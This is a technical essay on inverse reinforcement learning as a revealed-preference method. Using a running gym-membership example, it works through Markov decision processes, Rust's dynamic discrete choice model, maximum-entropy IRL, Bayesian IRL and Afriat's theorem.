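# Inverse Reinforcement Learning as a Revealed-Preference Method

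## Preferences, choices and the problem of inferring rewards

Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) is a branch of machine learning in which researchers observe behaviour and infer a reward function that would account for it. A reward function assigns a number to what an agent does in each situation. In ordinary reinforcement learning, a programmer writes this function and an algorithm searches for behaviour that collects as much reward as possible. Economists have worked on a closely related problem since the 1930s under the name of revealed preference, inferring what people prefer from what they choose. The main formal difference, according to AIhub's *Understanding the impact of misspecification in inverse reinforcement learning* (2023), is that research on eliciting preferences typically deals with single decisions, whereas IRL deals with sequences in which one choice affects the situations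 that follow.

Someone who infers a reward from a person's behaviour will usually also want to say that the reward shows what the person prefers. But "prefers" has two senses, and a person can prefer something in one sense and not in the other.

### Two senses of preference

A woman pays for a gym membership in January, but by March she spends nearly every evening at home. One Sunday she tells a friend that an evening at the gym is better for her than an evening on the sofa, that she enjoys it once she is there, and that she would like to go more often. The next evening she stays at home again.

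In one sense she prefers the sofa, because she will stay there if she is at home on a weekday evening with both options open. This is a *choice disposition*, a tendency to pick one option over another in given circumstances, whatever the person thinks of the options. In another sense she prefers the gym, because she ranks it higher when she compares the two. This is an *evaluative ranking*, a person's own ordering of options as better or worse, which may or may not determine what she chooses.

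The two senses of preference usually agree, as when a man who thinks tea is better than coffee orders tea. The distinction matters when they diverge and someone wants to act on a person's preferences. The gym owner deciding how many treadmills to buy needs to know the woman's choice disposition and can ignore what she says, while a friend who wants to help her needs to know her ranking.

However, her Sunday remarks aren't enough to establish what that ranking is. She may be repeating what she thinks a sensible person ought to say, and her evenings at home may be better evidence of what she values. A mismatch between what people say and what they do needs explaining, but we can't tell from the mismatch alone which to trust. Some economists, starting with Paul Samuelson, tried to avoid this difficulty by building their theory on choices alone.

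### Markov decision processes

Both fields need a model of repeated choice, and the standard one is the Markov decision process. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rawat and Rust, 2026), a survey of the econometric and machine-learning work, defines it with five parts. It has a set of *states*, each describing whatever about the present situation affects what happens next, and a set of *actions* available to the agent in each state. The *transition law* $p(s' \mid s, a)$ gives the probability that the next state is $s'$ when the agent takes action $a$ in state $s$. ("Markov" refers to the assumption that, given the present state and action, the earlier history makes no further difference.) The *reward function* $r(s, a)$, which economists call utility, gives a number for each state and action. The *discount factor* $\gamma$, a number between 0 and 1, sets how much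 later rewards count. A reward $t$ steps away is multiplied by $\gamma^t$, so with a discount factor of 0.9, a reward ten steps away keeps about 35 per cent of its weight.

A *policy* $\pi$ is a rule that gives the probability of each action in each state. Its *value function* is the discounted sum of rewards that an agent following the policy can expect from a given starting state:

$$V_\pi(s) = E_\pi\left[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t\, r(s_t, a_t) \,\middle|\, s_0 = s\right].$$

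The *forward problem* runs from reward to behaviour: given the states, actions, transition law, discount factor and rewards, find the policy with the highest value. The best attainable value satisfies an equation due to the mathematician Richard Bellman,

$$V(s) = \max_a \left[\, r(s,a) + \gamma \sum_{s'} p(s' \mid s, a)\, V(s') \,\right].$$

The value of a state is the most that any action there can yield, counting the immediate reward and the discounted value of wherever the action leads. The quantity inside the brackets is the value of one action, usually written $Q(s,a)$. An optimal agent picks an action with the highest $Q$.

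### The gym example

A small version of the woman's situation can illustrate the method. It has two states, home and gym, and she has a choice only at home.

| State | Action | Reward | Next state |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Home | Stay | 0 | Home |
| Home | Travel | −1 | Gym |
| Gym | Exercise and return | 2 | Home |

The discount factor is 0.9, and every transition is certain. The journey brings a penalty now and a benefit one step later. People describe going to the gym in roughly the same way.

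One way to solve the problem is to start with any policy, compute its value, look for an action that would do better, and repeat until no action does. Rawat and Rust trace this method to Ronald Howard's work of 1960. If the starting policy is always to stay, home is worth 0, because she collects nothing there, and the gym is worth 2, because one workout followed by endless evenings at home yields 2. The next step is to check whether travelling would do better. A single trip has a reward of $-1$ and leads one step later to the gym, which is worth 2, so its value is $-1 + 0.9 \times 2 = 0.8$. This is more than 0, so the policy changes to always travelling.

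The value of always travelling comes from two equations, one for each state:

$$V(\text{home}) = -1 + 0.9\,V(\text{gym}), \qquad V(\text{gym}) = 2 + 0.9\,V(\text{home}).$$

Substituting the second into the first gives $V(\text{home}) = 0.8 + 0.81\,V(\text{home})$, so home is worth $0.8 / 0.19$, or about 4.21, and the gym about 5.79. Staying in for one evening and travelling from the next onwards would be worth $0.9 \times 4.21$, or about 3.79, which is less than 4.21. No change of action helps, so the procedure stops. Always travelling is optimal and is worth about 4.21 at home, compared with 0 for always staying.

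Travelling only some evenings is worse than always travelling. If she decides by tossing a fair coin each evening, home is worth about 2.76. In models of this kind, the best policy generally picks one action in each state with certainty. This is awkward when fitting the model to people, because the same person may go out on Tuesday and stay in on Wednesday in what look like the same circumstances.

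The answer also depends on the discount factor $\gamma$. Travelling beats staying whenever $-1 + 2\gamma$ is positive, which means $\gamma$ is above one half. A person who faces the same rewards but gives tomorrow less than half the weight of today will stay at home, and within the model this is not a mistake.

### The inverse problem

The forward solution wrongly predicts what the woman with the unused membership will do. If the rewards in the table are her own evaluation of travelling and exercising, and she discounts at 0.9, she should go every time, but she does not go. An observer who has only the record of her evenings has to infer her rewards from her choices.

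In 1998, the computer scientist Stuart Russell raised the question of how to infer an agent's rewards from its behaviour. *Algorithms for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Ng and Russell, 2000) gave it the form that the field still uses. The researcher starts with measurements of an agent's behaviour over time in a variety of circumstances, along with measurements of what the agent could sense, if needed, and a model of the environment, if available. The task is to determine the reward function that the agent is optimising. This assumes that such a function exists and that the agent does optimise it.

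Ng and Russell had a scientific motive and an engineering one. Researchers who model how animals and people learn had often treated the reward function as known, when it should be investigated empirically. A foraging bee, for example, trades nectar against flight time and the risk from wind and predators, and no biologist can know the relative weights in advance. In engineering, the designer of an artificial agent may have only a rough idea of which reward would produce the behaviour she wants. Most people can recognise good driving, and many can demonstrate it, but few could specify how much worse it is to cut in on another car than to arrive a minute late.

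Researchers have since applied the idea widely. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL* (Kang, 2026) lists economists who observe workers choosing between job offers, marketing analysts with records of coupon use, health researchers who study the trade-offs implicit in physicians' treatment decisions, and engineers who record expert helicopter pilots. In each case, the data include states, actions and next states, but not rewards.

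The observer of the gym-goer can infer something from such a log. Suppose he knows that she discounts at 0.9, that a workout is worth 2 to her and that an evening in is worth 0, and he assumes that she chooses optimally. Staying at home is optimal only if a trip is worth 0 or less, so he infers that the journey has a reward of −1.8 or lower. She would put it at −1. The inferred reward reproduces her choices perfectly but contradicts her own evaluation. Other rewards would also fit, since any given behaviour is consistent with many reward functions, including one that is zero everywhere.

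A researcher might drop the assumption that the agent chooses optimally. Rothkopf and Dimitrakakis (2011), in *Preference elicitation and inverse reinforcement learning*, allow the agent to fall short by the standard of its own preferences. In the version they estimate, better actions are more probable than worse ones, by a margin that is also inferred from the data. In their experiments, they accurately recovered the agent's preferences from imperfect behaviour, then computed policies that served those preferences better than the agent's own policy did. This result makes sense only if a preference is more than a disposition to choose, because no policy can fit an agent's dispositions better than the agent's own. It also depends on the agent being nearly optimal and making errors of the assumed form. If a woman spends her evenings on the sofa and these choices are errors, they all go the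 same way, and a method that assumes better actions are more common will infer that she likes the sofa.

### Describing behaviour and explaining it

A researcher can also describe what people do without trying to solve the inverse problem. Econometricians call the result a reduced-form model, which summarises how behaviour varies with circumstances and makes no claim about the preferences behind it. In *structural estimation*, the researcher estimates the preferences and beliefs assumed to generate the behaviour. Rawat and Rust see the same division in machine learning. An imitation-learning algorithm learns from examples which action goes with which state, without needing to assume that the actions are good. IRL needs some assumption that connects actions to rewards, but this lets it predict behaviour in circumstances that the data don't cover.

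A second gym member has the rewards in the table and acts on them, so he travels whenever he is at home. Then the bus becomes unreliable and half his trips fail. Each failed trip loses him 1 and leaves him at home. His rewards have not changed, but always setting out is now worth about −0.69, so he does better to stay in. An imitator who had learned only "when at home, travel" would still predict travel. An observer who had inferred his rewards could put the new transition law into the forward problem and predict that he stops, provided that the inferred rewards were the right ones among the many that fit his earlier behaviour. This is the appeal of Ng and Russell's claim, quoted in The Gradient's *Learning from humans*, that the reward function is "the most succinct, robust, and transferable definition of the task".

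Economists want structural estimates for the same reason. Denmark has long had one of the world's highest taxes on new cars, and the rate has varied so little that the historical record is a poor guide to what a cut would do. Rawat and Rust describe a 2022 study in which Gillingham and colleagues estimated consumers' preferences from the market under the high tax, then computed the market's equilibrium under other rates. They found that combining a lower tax on new cars with a higher tax on petrol could raise total revenue from cars, reduce carbon dioxide emissions and leave most citizens better off. The first two findings depend only on correctly forecasting what people would buy and how much they would drive. The third also depends on the estimated utility measuring how well off people are, which accurate forecasts alone can't establish.

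Machine learning researchers usually want an agent that performs well, and inferring the reward may be only a means to that end. Abbeel and Ng (2004), in *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, proved that their algorithm performs nearly as well as the expert, measured by the expert's unknown reward function, even though it may never recover that function. Ratia, Montesano and Martinez-Cantin (2012), in *On the Performance of Maximum Likelihood Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, observe that most of the newer algorithms at the time had the same aim and focused less on finding the actual reward. A method can therefore succeed by the field's standards without identifying the expert's preferences.

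In the largest published application of inverse reinforcement learning that Rawat and Rust know of, Barnes and colleagues fitted a reward function with 360 million parameters to 110 million trips in Google Maps. The function captured how travellers trade traffic and distance against hills, safety and scenery, and the recommended routes improved by 16 to 24 per cent on a measure of route quality. But even with this much data, a driver who takes the motorway out of habit looks the same as one who has thought it over and judges it best.

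Researchers and philosophers can interpret such a fitted reward in four ways. On the first view, it summarises her choices, so giving the woman a large penalty for travel is a compact way of recording that she stays at home. On the second, it represents a hidden cause of her choices, something in her that produces the evenings at home and would produce different behaviour if her circumstances changed. On the third, it is her own evaluation, which her choices express imperfectly, so the researcher has to model her errors to infer it. On the fourth, her ranking of the gym and the sofa depends on the context, such as Sunday morning or Monday night, and there may be no single ranking to recover.

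## The model that econometrics and inverse reinforcement learning share

Whichever of these views a researcher holds, she will probably compute the reward from the same model. Econometricians reached it in the 1980s by adding unseen payoffs to a Markov decision process, and machine-learning researchers reached it about twenty years later through entropy. The equations match, but the two groups explain differently why a person goes out on Tuesday and stays in on Wednesday. Whether either choice was a mistake depends on which explanation is right.

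### Rust's bus engines

In 1987 the economist John Rust published a model of a manager who maintains a fleet of buses. At regular intervals the manager checks how far each bus has run on its present engine, then keeps the engine or replaces it. Engines cost more to run as they age, but replacing one is expensive and sets the mileage back to zero. The state is the mileage, the actions are "keep" and "replace", and the rewards are the costs with a minus sign. As with the gym, replacing an engine brings a loss now and a benefit later.

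Without unseen payoffs, the manager's best policy would typically be to replace every engine above a cut-off mileage. But in real records, two buses reach the same mileage and he replaces only one of the engines. The model gives at least one of those choices a probability of zero, so the whole record has a probability of zero whatever the costs are, and the researcher can't tell which set of costs fits better.

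Rust's answer was that the manager sees things the researcher does not. For example, a driver may have complained about a noise, or the bus may already be in the workshop for something else. In the model, the payoff from action $a$ is $r(s,a) + \varepsilon(a)$, where $\varepsilon(a)$ is a *preference shock*, a part of the payoff that the agent sees but the observer doesn't. The manager still takes the best action given everything he sees, so his choices look random only to someone who can't see the shocks.

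To make the model computable, Rust added assumptions about the shocks. The shocks are added to the reward and do not interact with it. Once the mileage is known, this period's shocks carry no information about the next period's shocks, and they affect the next mileage only through the manager's action. Each action has its own independent shock, drawn from an extreme value (Gumbel) distribution with mean zero and scale parameter $\sigma$. These are strong assumptions. A manager who distrusts a particular bus will presumably still distrust it next month, but the model rules that out unless the distrust is part of the recorded state. Rawat and Rust call both the distribution and the independence assumption restrictive, and explain that economists adopted them largely to keep the computation manageable.

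### From shocks to the softmax rule

Let $Q(s,a)$ be the value of an action before adding its current shock, which is the immediate reward plus the discounted value of whatever follows. The manager takes the action with the highest $Q(s,a) + \varepsilon(a)$. To value the future, he needs the average of that maximum over future shocks. This average has a simple formula when the shocks follow a Gumbel distribution, but not for most other distributions.

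Take $\sigma = 1$, and leave out a constant that centres the shocks at zero. The probability that $Q(s,a) + \varepsilon(a)$ falls below some number $x$ is then $\exp(-e^{-(x - Q(s,a))})$. The largest of several independent quantities falls below $x$ only if all of them do, so the probabilities multiply:

$$\prod_a \exp\!\left(-e^{-(x - Q(s,a))}\right) = \exp\!\left(-e^{-x} \sum_a e^{Q(s,a)}\right).$$

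The right-hand side is another Gumbel distribution, with $\log \sum_a e^{Q(s,a)}$ in the place where $Q(s,a)$ stood before. With centred shocks, that logarithm is the average of the maximum. For any scale, the value of a state before the shocks arrive is

$$V(s) = \sigma \log \sum_a \exp\!\left(\frac{Q(s,a)}{\sigma}\right).$$

Economists call this the log-sum. It lies between the largest $Q$ and the largest $Q$ plus $\sigma$ times the logarithm of the number of actions. The excess over the largest $Q$ is the manager's gain from having a choice, because more options make it more likely that one of them has a favourable shock.

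The definition of $Q$ completes the model:

$$Q(s,a) = r(s,a) + \gamma \sum_{s'} p(s' \mid s,a)\, V(s').$$

Together, the two equations form the *soft Bellman equation*, which is Bellman's equation with the log-sum in place of the maximum. Kang proves that it has exactly one solution and that repeated substitution converges to it from any starting guess, because each round multiplies the largest error by at most $\gamma$.

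The researcher also needs the probability of each choice. The best of the rival actions has a Gumbel distribution too, so this reduces to the chance that one Gumbel quantity exceeds another, which works out as

$$\pi(a \mid s) = \frac{\exp(Q(s,a)/\sigma)}{\sum_{a'} \exp(Q(s,a')/\sigma)}.$$

This is the *softmax rule*, which economists call multinomial logit. The choice probabilities depend only on differences in $Q$. At a scale of 1, an action whose $Q$ is 1 higher than another's is about 2.7 times as likely to be chosen. As the scale shrinks towards zero, the agent almost always takes the action with the highest $Q$, and as the scale grows, the actions become equally likely.

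### The gym example with shocks

Suppose the woman with the gym membership has the rewards from the earlier table, a discount factor of 0.9 and shocks of scale 1. At the gym she has only one action, so $V(\text{gym}) = 2 + 0.9\,V(\text{home})$. At home, staying has $Q = 0.9\,V(\text{home})$ and travelling has $Q = -1 + 0.9\,V(\text{gym})$, which equals $0.8 + 0.81\,V(\text{home})$. The log-sum of the two must equal $V(\text{home})$, which simplifies to

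$$0.1\,V(\text{home}) = \log\!\left(1 + e^{\,0.8 - 0.09\,V(\text{home})}\right).$$

The solution is about 7.55. Staying then has a $Q$ of about 6.80, and travelling has a $Q$ of about 6.92. The difference of 0.12 gives her a 53 per cent chance of travelling on any evening that she starts at home.

Without shocks, home was worth 4.21 and she travelled every time. With shocks, home is worth 7.55 and she travels about half the time. The rewards in the table account for about 2.87 of that, close to the value of tossing a coin each evening. The other 4.68 comes from the shocks, which average zero across all the options, but she picks the options on which they are high.

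The 7.55 also depends on centring the shocks at zero. If they came from the standard Gumbel distribution, whose mean is about 0.58, home would be worth about 13.3, but she would still travel 53 per cent of the time. We therefore can't tell from her choices which total is right.

### The same rule from maximum entropy

In Ng and Russell's early method, the researcher looks for a reward under which the observed behaviour beats every alternative by as wide a margin as possible. Brian Ziebart and colleagues objected in 2010 that this assumes the demonstrated behaviour is clearly the best, when real demonstrations are noisy and people care about things the researcher has not recorded. Their alternative, *maximum causal entropy* IRL, leads to the softmax rule without using shocks.

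The researcher lists features of each state and action, such as whether the woman makes a trip or does a workout. He adds up each feature over the observed sequence, discounting later occurrences, and calls the totals $\mu$. He then looks for a policy whose expected totals match $\mu$. Usually many policies do, because the same count of trips could come from a woman who keeps to a fixed timetable or from one who decides afresh each evening.

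Ziebart and colleagues chose among these policies with a principle due to the physicist Edwin Jaynes, which is to assume as little as possible beyond what the data require. The measure of how little a policy assumes is its entropy. If the policy gives each action $a$ the probability $q_a$ in some state, its entropy there is $H(q) = -\sum_a q_a \log q_a$, which is zero when one action is certain and highest when all are equally likely. The problem is

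$$\max_\pi\; E_\pi\!\left[\sum_t \gamma^t H(\pi(\cdot \mid s_t))\right] \quad \text{subject to} \quad E_\pi\!\left[\sum_t \gamma^t f(s_t, a_t)\right] = \mu,$$

where $f(s,a)$ is the list of features and $H(\pi(\cdot \mid s_t))$ is the policy's entropy in the state reached at step $t$.

The standard way to handle such a constraint is to give each feature a Lagrange multiplier and add the features, weighted by their multipliers, to the objective. With multipliers $\theta$, the policy must maximise the expected discounted sum of $\theta \cdot f(s,a) + H(\pi(\cdot \mid s))$. This is a Markov decision process with a bonus for randomness and the reward $\theta \cdot f(s,a)$, so the multipliers that enforce the constraint are also the weights of a reward function.

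In each state, the agent in this problem chooses probabilities $q_a$ to maximise $\sum_a q_a Q(s,a) + H(q)$. At the maximum, $Q(s,a) - \log q_a - 1$ must be the same for every action, since otherwise moving some probability from one action to another would increase this sum. So $q_a$ is proportional to $e^{Q(s,a)}$, which is the softmax rule. Substituting this rule back gives the maximum value, $\log \sum_a e^{Q(s,a)}$, which is the log-sum.

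Kang states the result as an equivalence theorem. If the shocks have scale 1 and mean zero, and the entropy bonus has weight 1, then the same reward and discount factor give the same $Q$, the same policy and the same distribution of observed sequences in both models. Therefore, no record of states and actions, however long, can distinguish the two models.

Using causal entropy corrects an earlier version of the method. In 2008 Ziebart and colleagues maximised the entropy of whole sequences, which includes randomness in the environment as well as in the person's choices. If the bus to the gym is unreliable, uncertainty about whether it will come then counts in favour of setting out, which biases the modelled agent towards risk. Causal entropy includes only the randomness in the choices. The two versions agree when each action has only one possible outcome, which is a reasonable approximation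 on a road network.

Ziebart and colleagues applied the 2008 method to taxi drivers' routes in Pittsburgh. Rawat and Rust report that it correctly predicted nearly 80 per cent of paths in data not used to fit the model. This was an early sign that the model could predict real behaviour.

### Why the entropy solution also maximises the likelihood

Rust used maximum likelihood rather than entropy, choosing the parameters that made the observed choices most probable. When rewards have the form $\theta \cdot f(s,a)$, both methods give the same $\theta$.

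At a scale of 1, the logarithm of the softmax rule is $\log \pi_\theta(a \mid s) = Q_\theta(s,a) - V_\theta(s)$. Writing out $Q$ gives

$$\log \pi_\theta(a \mid s) = \theta \cdot f(s,a) + \gamma E[V_\theta(s')] - V_\theta(s).$$

Now add these up along the observed sequence, multiplying the term at step $t$ by $\gamma^t$. On average, the discounted value of the next state at each step cancels the value subtracted at the following step. The reward along the way and the value at the start are all that remain:

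$$L(\theta) = \theta \cdot \mu - V_\theta(s_0).$$

The entropy problem leads to the same expression. For fixed Lagrange multipliers $\theta$, the agent can achieve at most $V_\theta(s_0) - \theta \cdot \mu$. The multipliers that enforce the constraint minimise this value, which is the same as maximising $L(\theta)$.

Raising the weight on a feature increases the first term of $L$ by the observed count of that feature and increases the starting value by the count that the model predicts. The slope of $L$ is therefore the observed count minus the predicted count. It is zero when the two match, which was the constraint in the entropy problem.

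The cancellation is exact on average but can be inexact in a finite record. If the buses happened to come on time more often than the transition law implies, the values of the states that followed won't quite cancel. In *Structural Estimation of Markov Decision Processes in High-Dimensional State Space*, Zeng, Hong and Garcia (2024) therefore prove the equivalence for a surrogate likelihood that leaves out this discrepancy. They show that the surrogate's error shrinks at least as fast as one over the square root of the number of observed sequences.

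With linear rewards, the surrogate is concave, so a hill-climbing algorithm can't get stuck at a local maximum below the global one. Rust's likelihood gives later observations the same weight as earlier ones, and it need not be concave. Zeng and colleagues report that it isn't for one group of buses in his data. So the two traditions use exactly the same model, but their estimates may differ slightly when data are limited.

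### Fitting the model

Rust's algorithm is called the *nested fixed point*. The researcher first estimates the transition law from the record of how mileage grows, then guesses the cost parameters. For that guess, the researcher solves the soft Bellman equation, uses the solution to compute the softmax probabilities, and computes the likelihood of the manager's actual choices. An outer search adjusts the guess to raise the likelihood. The algorithm is "nested" because the equation's solution, which is a fixed point, has to be computed again inside the search for every new guess.

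The entropy algorithm has the same structure. A backward pass solves the soft Bellman equation for the current weights. A forward pass follows the resulting policy and counts the features it would produce. The algorithm then changes each weight in proportion to the observed count minus the predicted count.

Suppose the woman travels on only one in twenty of the evenings she starts at home. The observer fixes the reward of the workout at 2 and of an evening in at 0, and wants to infer that of the journey. Her record contains a discounted total of 0.48 trips. He starts from a guess of −1 and adjusts it by half the difference each time.

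| Reward of the journey | Chance of travelling | Predicted trips | Observed minus predicted |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| −1.00 | 53% | 3.59 | −3.11 |
| −2.56 | 26% | 2.13 | −1.65 |
| −3.38 | 15% | 1.33 | −0.85 |
| −3.80 | 11% | 0.99 | −0.51 |
| … | … | … | … |
| −4.70 | 5% | 0.48 | 0 |

The model keeps predicting too many trips, so the algorithm keeps making the journey worse, until it settles at −4.70.

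The estimate depends heavily on the assumed scale of the shocks. The same behaviour implies −3.25 if the scale is 0.5 and −7.60 if it is 2. As the scale approaches zero, the estimate approaches −1.8, the highest value consistent with her always staying in if she chose without shocks. The observer can't determine the scale from her record alone. He has also fixed two of the three rewards by assumption, which is called normalisation.

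Solving the soft Bellman equation repeatedly takes a lot of computation. Rust's preferred method takes few steps, but the work in each step grows with the cube of the number of states. Zeng and colleagues reduce the computation by not fully solving the equation before each change to the reward. Their algorithm alternates between improving the policy by one step and adjusting the reward by one step, and they prove that both still converge.

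Joseph Hotz and Robert Miller had found another way around the problem in 1993. The manager has already solved his decision problem, and the solution is visible in how often he replaces engines at each mileage. Under the softmax rule, the logarithm of the ratio of two choice probabilities is the difference between their $Q$ values, divided by the scale. The average shock on an action when the agent takes it is $-\sigma \log \pi(a \mid s)$. A researcher can therefore estimate the choice probabilities from the record and use them to calculate, once, the expected future features and shocks that follow each action. If the reward is linear in the features, these quantities stay the same throughout the search for the weights, so the researcher can estimate the weights with an ordinary logit regression. The method is less precise than Rust's because errors in the estimated frequencies carry over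 into the weights. This matters most when there are many states and the manager has visited each only a few times.

### Was the unusual choice a mistake?

The woman who travels one evening in twenty has a few trips in her log. A researcher has to explain them, and the possible explanations imply different things about her.

In dynamic discrete choice, she had a reason each time she travelled, perhaps a friend's offer of a lift. By Hotz and Miller's formula, the average shock in favour of travelling on the evenings when she goes is $-\log 0.05$, or about 3.0. On the other nineteen evenings no such benefit appeared, and staying in was best. She never makes a mistake in this model, and the rarer a choice is, the larger the unseen benefit it implies. A lasting influence such as habit can't count as a shock, because shocks don't persist from one evening to the next. If habit keeps her at home,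 it becomes part of the −4.70.

The entropy term can be interpreted in more than one way. Jaynes treated maximum entropy as a rule for drawing conclusions from limited information. On this reading, the randomness reflects the observer's uncertainty, and the model leaves open whether any particular trip was a mistake. Other researchers put entropy into the agent's own objective, as though she liked to vary her evenings. Randomising is then her best policy, so none of the actions it produces is an error. Rawat and Rust find this puzzling as economics, since it is unclear why anyone should care about the entropy of her own policy. A more natural version uses the entropy term to represent the effort of thinking. Zeng and colleagues describe an agent who chooses at random by default and must make more effort the further she departs from that default, an idea related to what economists call rational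 inattention. She may then take the worse option on a given evening because avoiding it would have taken more effort than it was worth.

Bayesian IRL, which Deepak Ramachandran and Eyal Amir introduced in 2007, treats an unusual choice as an error. The researcher starts with a probability distribution over possible reward functions, uses the softmax rule to calculate how probable the observed actions would be under each, and then updates the distribution. The updated distribution is useful when several reward functions fit about equally well. The softmax rule here uses the $Q$ values from the ordinary Bellman equation, so the agent evaluates each action as if she will choose perfectly from the next period onwards, even though she sometimes fails to choose the best action in the current one.

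Because of this, the method shares the softmax rule with the other two but isn't quite the same model. With the rewards in the original table, travelling has an ordinary $Q$ of 4.21 and staying has 3.79, so the chance of travelling is 60 per cent, compared with 53 per cent in the shared model. An observer who sees a woman travel 53 per cent of the time can fit her behaviour perfectly with either model, but he would infer a reward of −1 for the journey from the shared model and about −1.57 if he treated her lapses as errors.

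The two explanations also lead to opposite advice. Suppose a friend could get this woman to the gym every evening she starts at home. If her evenings in were errors, the value of her position would rise from 0.82 to 1.20. If they were responses to shocks, it would fall from 7.55 to 4.21, because she would be making the trip even when she had good reason not to. The friend can't tell from her attendance record which explanation is true. He would have to ask her why she stayed in, or find other evidence about what was different on those evenings.

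### Comparisons and corrections

Demonstrations are not the only behaviour that fits the softmax rule. Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, use it to interpret many kinds of human feedback to a robot. The researcher specifies the set of options $C$ that the person was choosing from and a map $\psi$ from each option to something the robot could do. The probability that the person picks option $c$ is then

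$$P(c \mid r, C) = \frac{\exp(\beta\, r(\psi(c)))}{\sum_{c' \in C} \exp(\beta\, r(\psi(c')))},$$

where $r$ is the total reward of a course of behaviour. The coefficient $\beta$ does the work of $1/\sigma$.

In a pairwise comparison, the set contains the two courses of behaviour that the researcher shows the person. With the rewards in the gym table, one trip followed by a workout is worth 0.8 after discounting, and an evening in is worth 0. At $\beta = 1$, a person with these rewards would pick the trip 69 per cent of the time.

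A correction, such as pushing a robot's arm away from a rug while it is moving, takes more interpretation. The options are all the pushes the person might have given, and the map takes each push to the smoothly altered path it would produce. Her choice is evidence that the altered path is better than those that other pushes would have produced. Jeon and colleagues similarly treat switching the robot off as a choice between stopping it where it is and letting it carry on. They warn that an unstated set of options is risky because the researcher may get it wrong. For example, if the person couldn't reach the arm from the other side, the robot can't learn anything from the fact that she didn't push it from there.

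"Reward-rational (implicit) choice" interprets $\beta$, the coefficient on reward in the Boltzmann choice rule, as a measure of how rational the person is, which is close to its interpretation in Bayesian IRL. The paper also derives the rule from an agent who settles for an option that is, on average, within some margin of the best. A wider margin means a lower $\beta$. In the paper's experiments on choosing which kind of feedback to request, demonstrations were the most informative early on, and comparisons became more useful later for refining the reward estimate.

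Since every kind of feedback has the same form, a researcher can combine them by multiplying the probabilities, with a separate $\beta$ for each. The woman's remark on Sunday that the gym is better than the sofa could enter as one comparison, alongside her log of evenings. But one remark has little effect against a few hundred evenings. A researcher who trusts the remark might lower the evenings' $\beta$ to give them less weight, reasoning that she isn't very rational on weekday nights. With a long record, this moves the estimate even further from what she said. A lower $\beta$ means more errors in both directions, and someone prone to those would go to the gym more often than one evening in twenty, so the model can fit her record only with a still larger dislike of the journey. This is why doubling the scale moved the estimate from −4.70 to −7.60. For the remark to have much effect, the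 researcher needs a model in which her errors mostly keep her at home.

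## First view: an inferred reward summarises choices

A researcher who takes the first view doesn't need such a model. The woman goes to the gym on one evening in twenty, and a reward of −4.70 for the journey reproduces that frequency. On this view, the reward only summarises how often she goes. It doesn't imply that she dislikes the journey, that her evenings at home are errors, or that anything in her head corresponds to it.

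The researcher can still use the number to predict choices that nobody has observed. If a regular lift raised the reward of the journey to −3.80, her chance of travelling under the same model would rise from 5 to 11 per cent.

### From Samuelson to Afriat

In 1938 Paul Samuelson tried to remove utility from economics. Economists explained purchases by the utility that goods gave people, but nobody could measure utility, and Samuelson thought this was a weak foundation for the subject. He started instead from a rule about purchases, now called the weak axiom of revealed preference. If a shopper buys one bundle of goods when she could have afforded another, she never buys the second when she could afford the first. An economist can check this using only prices and quantities.

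The weak axiom didn't yield everything that utility theory implies about demand, and Samuelson at first doubted that the missing part mattered. Hendrik Houthakker derived the missing part in 1950 by extending the axiom to chains of purchases. A shopper who obeys the extended axiom buys as if she were maximising some utility function. Economists could therefore recover utility from choices, although the programme had begun as an attempt to eliminate it. In 1967 Sydney Afriat showed how to construct the function from a finite record of purchases.

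### Afriat's theorem

Suppose a researcher has a record of $N$ purchases. On occasion $k$ the prices are $p_k$ and the shopper buys the bundle $x_k$. Both are lists with one entry per good, so she spends $p_k \cdot x_k$. A utility function *fits* the record if, on every occasion, the bundle she bought has at least as much utility as any bundle that cost the same or less. A function that gives every bundle the same utility would fit any record, so the theorem also requires that more of any good always raises utility.

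Afriat proved that a fitting function exists if and only if there are numbers $\phi_k$ and positive numbers $\lambda_k$ such that, for every pair of occasions $k$ and $s$,

$$\phi_s \le \phi_k + \lambda_k\, p_k \cdot (x_s - x_k).$$

Here $\phi_k$ is the utility of the bundle bought on occasion $k$, and $\lambda_k$ is roughly the utility of having one more pound to spend on that occasion. The inequality limits how much better another bundle can be, given how much more it would have cost. If such numbers exist, this function fits:

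$$U(x) = \min_k \left[\, \phi_k + \lambda_k\, p_k \cdot (x - x_k) \,\right].$$

Any bundle the shopper could afford on occasion $k$ has $p_k \cdot (x - x_k) \le 0$, so its utility is at most $\phi_k$. The inequalities guarantee that the bundle she bought has utility exactly $\phi_k$, so nothing she could afford was better.

A researcher can also test the record without finding these numbers, by checking for cycles. Suppose the consumer bought bundle 1 when she could afford bundle 2, bought bundle 2 when she could afford bundle 3, and so on along a chain. The Generalized Axiom of Revealed Preference (GARP) requires that when she bought the last bundle in the chain, bundle 1 was not cheaper than the last bundle. Afriat's theorem implies that a record satisfies GARP exactly when a fitting utility function exists.

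### A record that passes and one that fails

Suppose the woman cancels her membership and pays for each gym visit. She spends the rest of her leisure budget on films to watch at home.

| Week | Price of a visit | Price of a film | Visits | Films | Total spent |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | £2 | £2 | 3 | 3 | £12 |
| 2 | £4 | £2 | 1 | 4 | £12 |
| 3 | £1 | £2 | 0 | 5 | £10 |

Her choices in the first two weeks are consistent. In week 1 she could have bought the week 2 bundle for £10, so she chose three visits and three films over one visit and four films. In week 2 the week 1 bundle would have cost £18, more than she spent, so the second choice doesn't contradict the first.

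To construct a utility function, set both $\lambda$s to 1. Afriat's inequalities then require that $\phi_1$ exceed $\phi_2$ by at least 2 and at most 6. With $\phi_1 = 16$ and $\phi_2 = 12$, the formula gives

$$U = \min\left[\, 2 \times \text{visits} + 2 \times \text{films} + 4,\;\; 4 \times \text{visits} + 2 \times \text{films} \,\right].$$

In this function, each film is worth 2, the first two visits are worth 4 each, and any further visits are worth 2 each. Setting $\phi_1 = 14$ gives another function that fits her purchases equally well, but in which only the first visit is worth 4. We therefore can't tell from her record how much she values a second visit.

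A researcher can still make a prediction that holds for every function that fits. In week 3 a visit costs £1, a film costs £2 and she has £10 to spend. To satisfy GARP, she must buy more than two visits.

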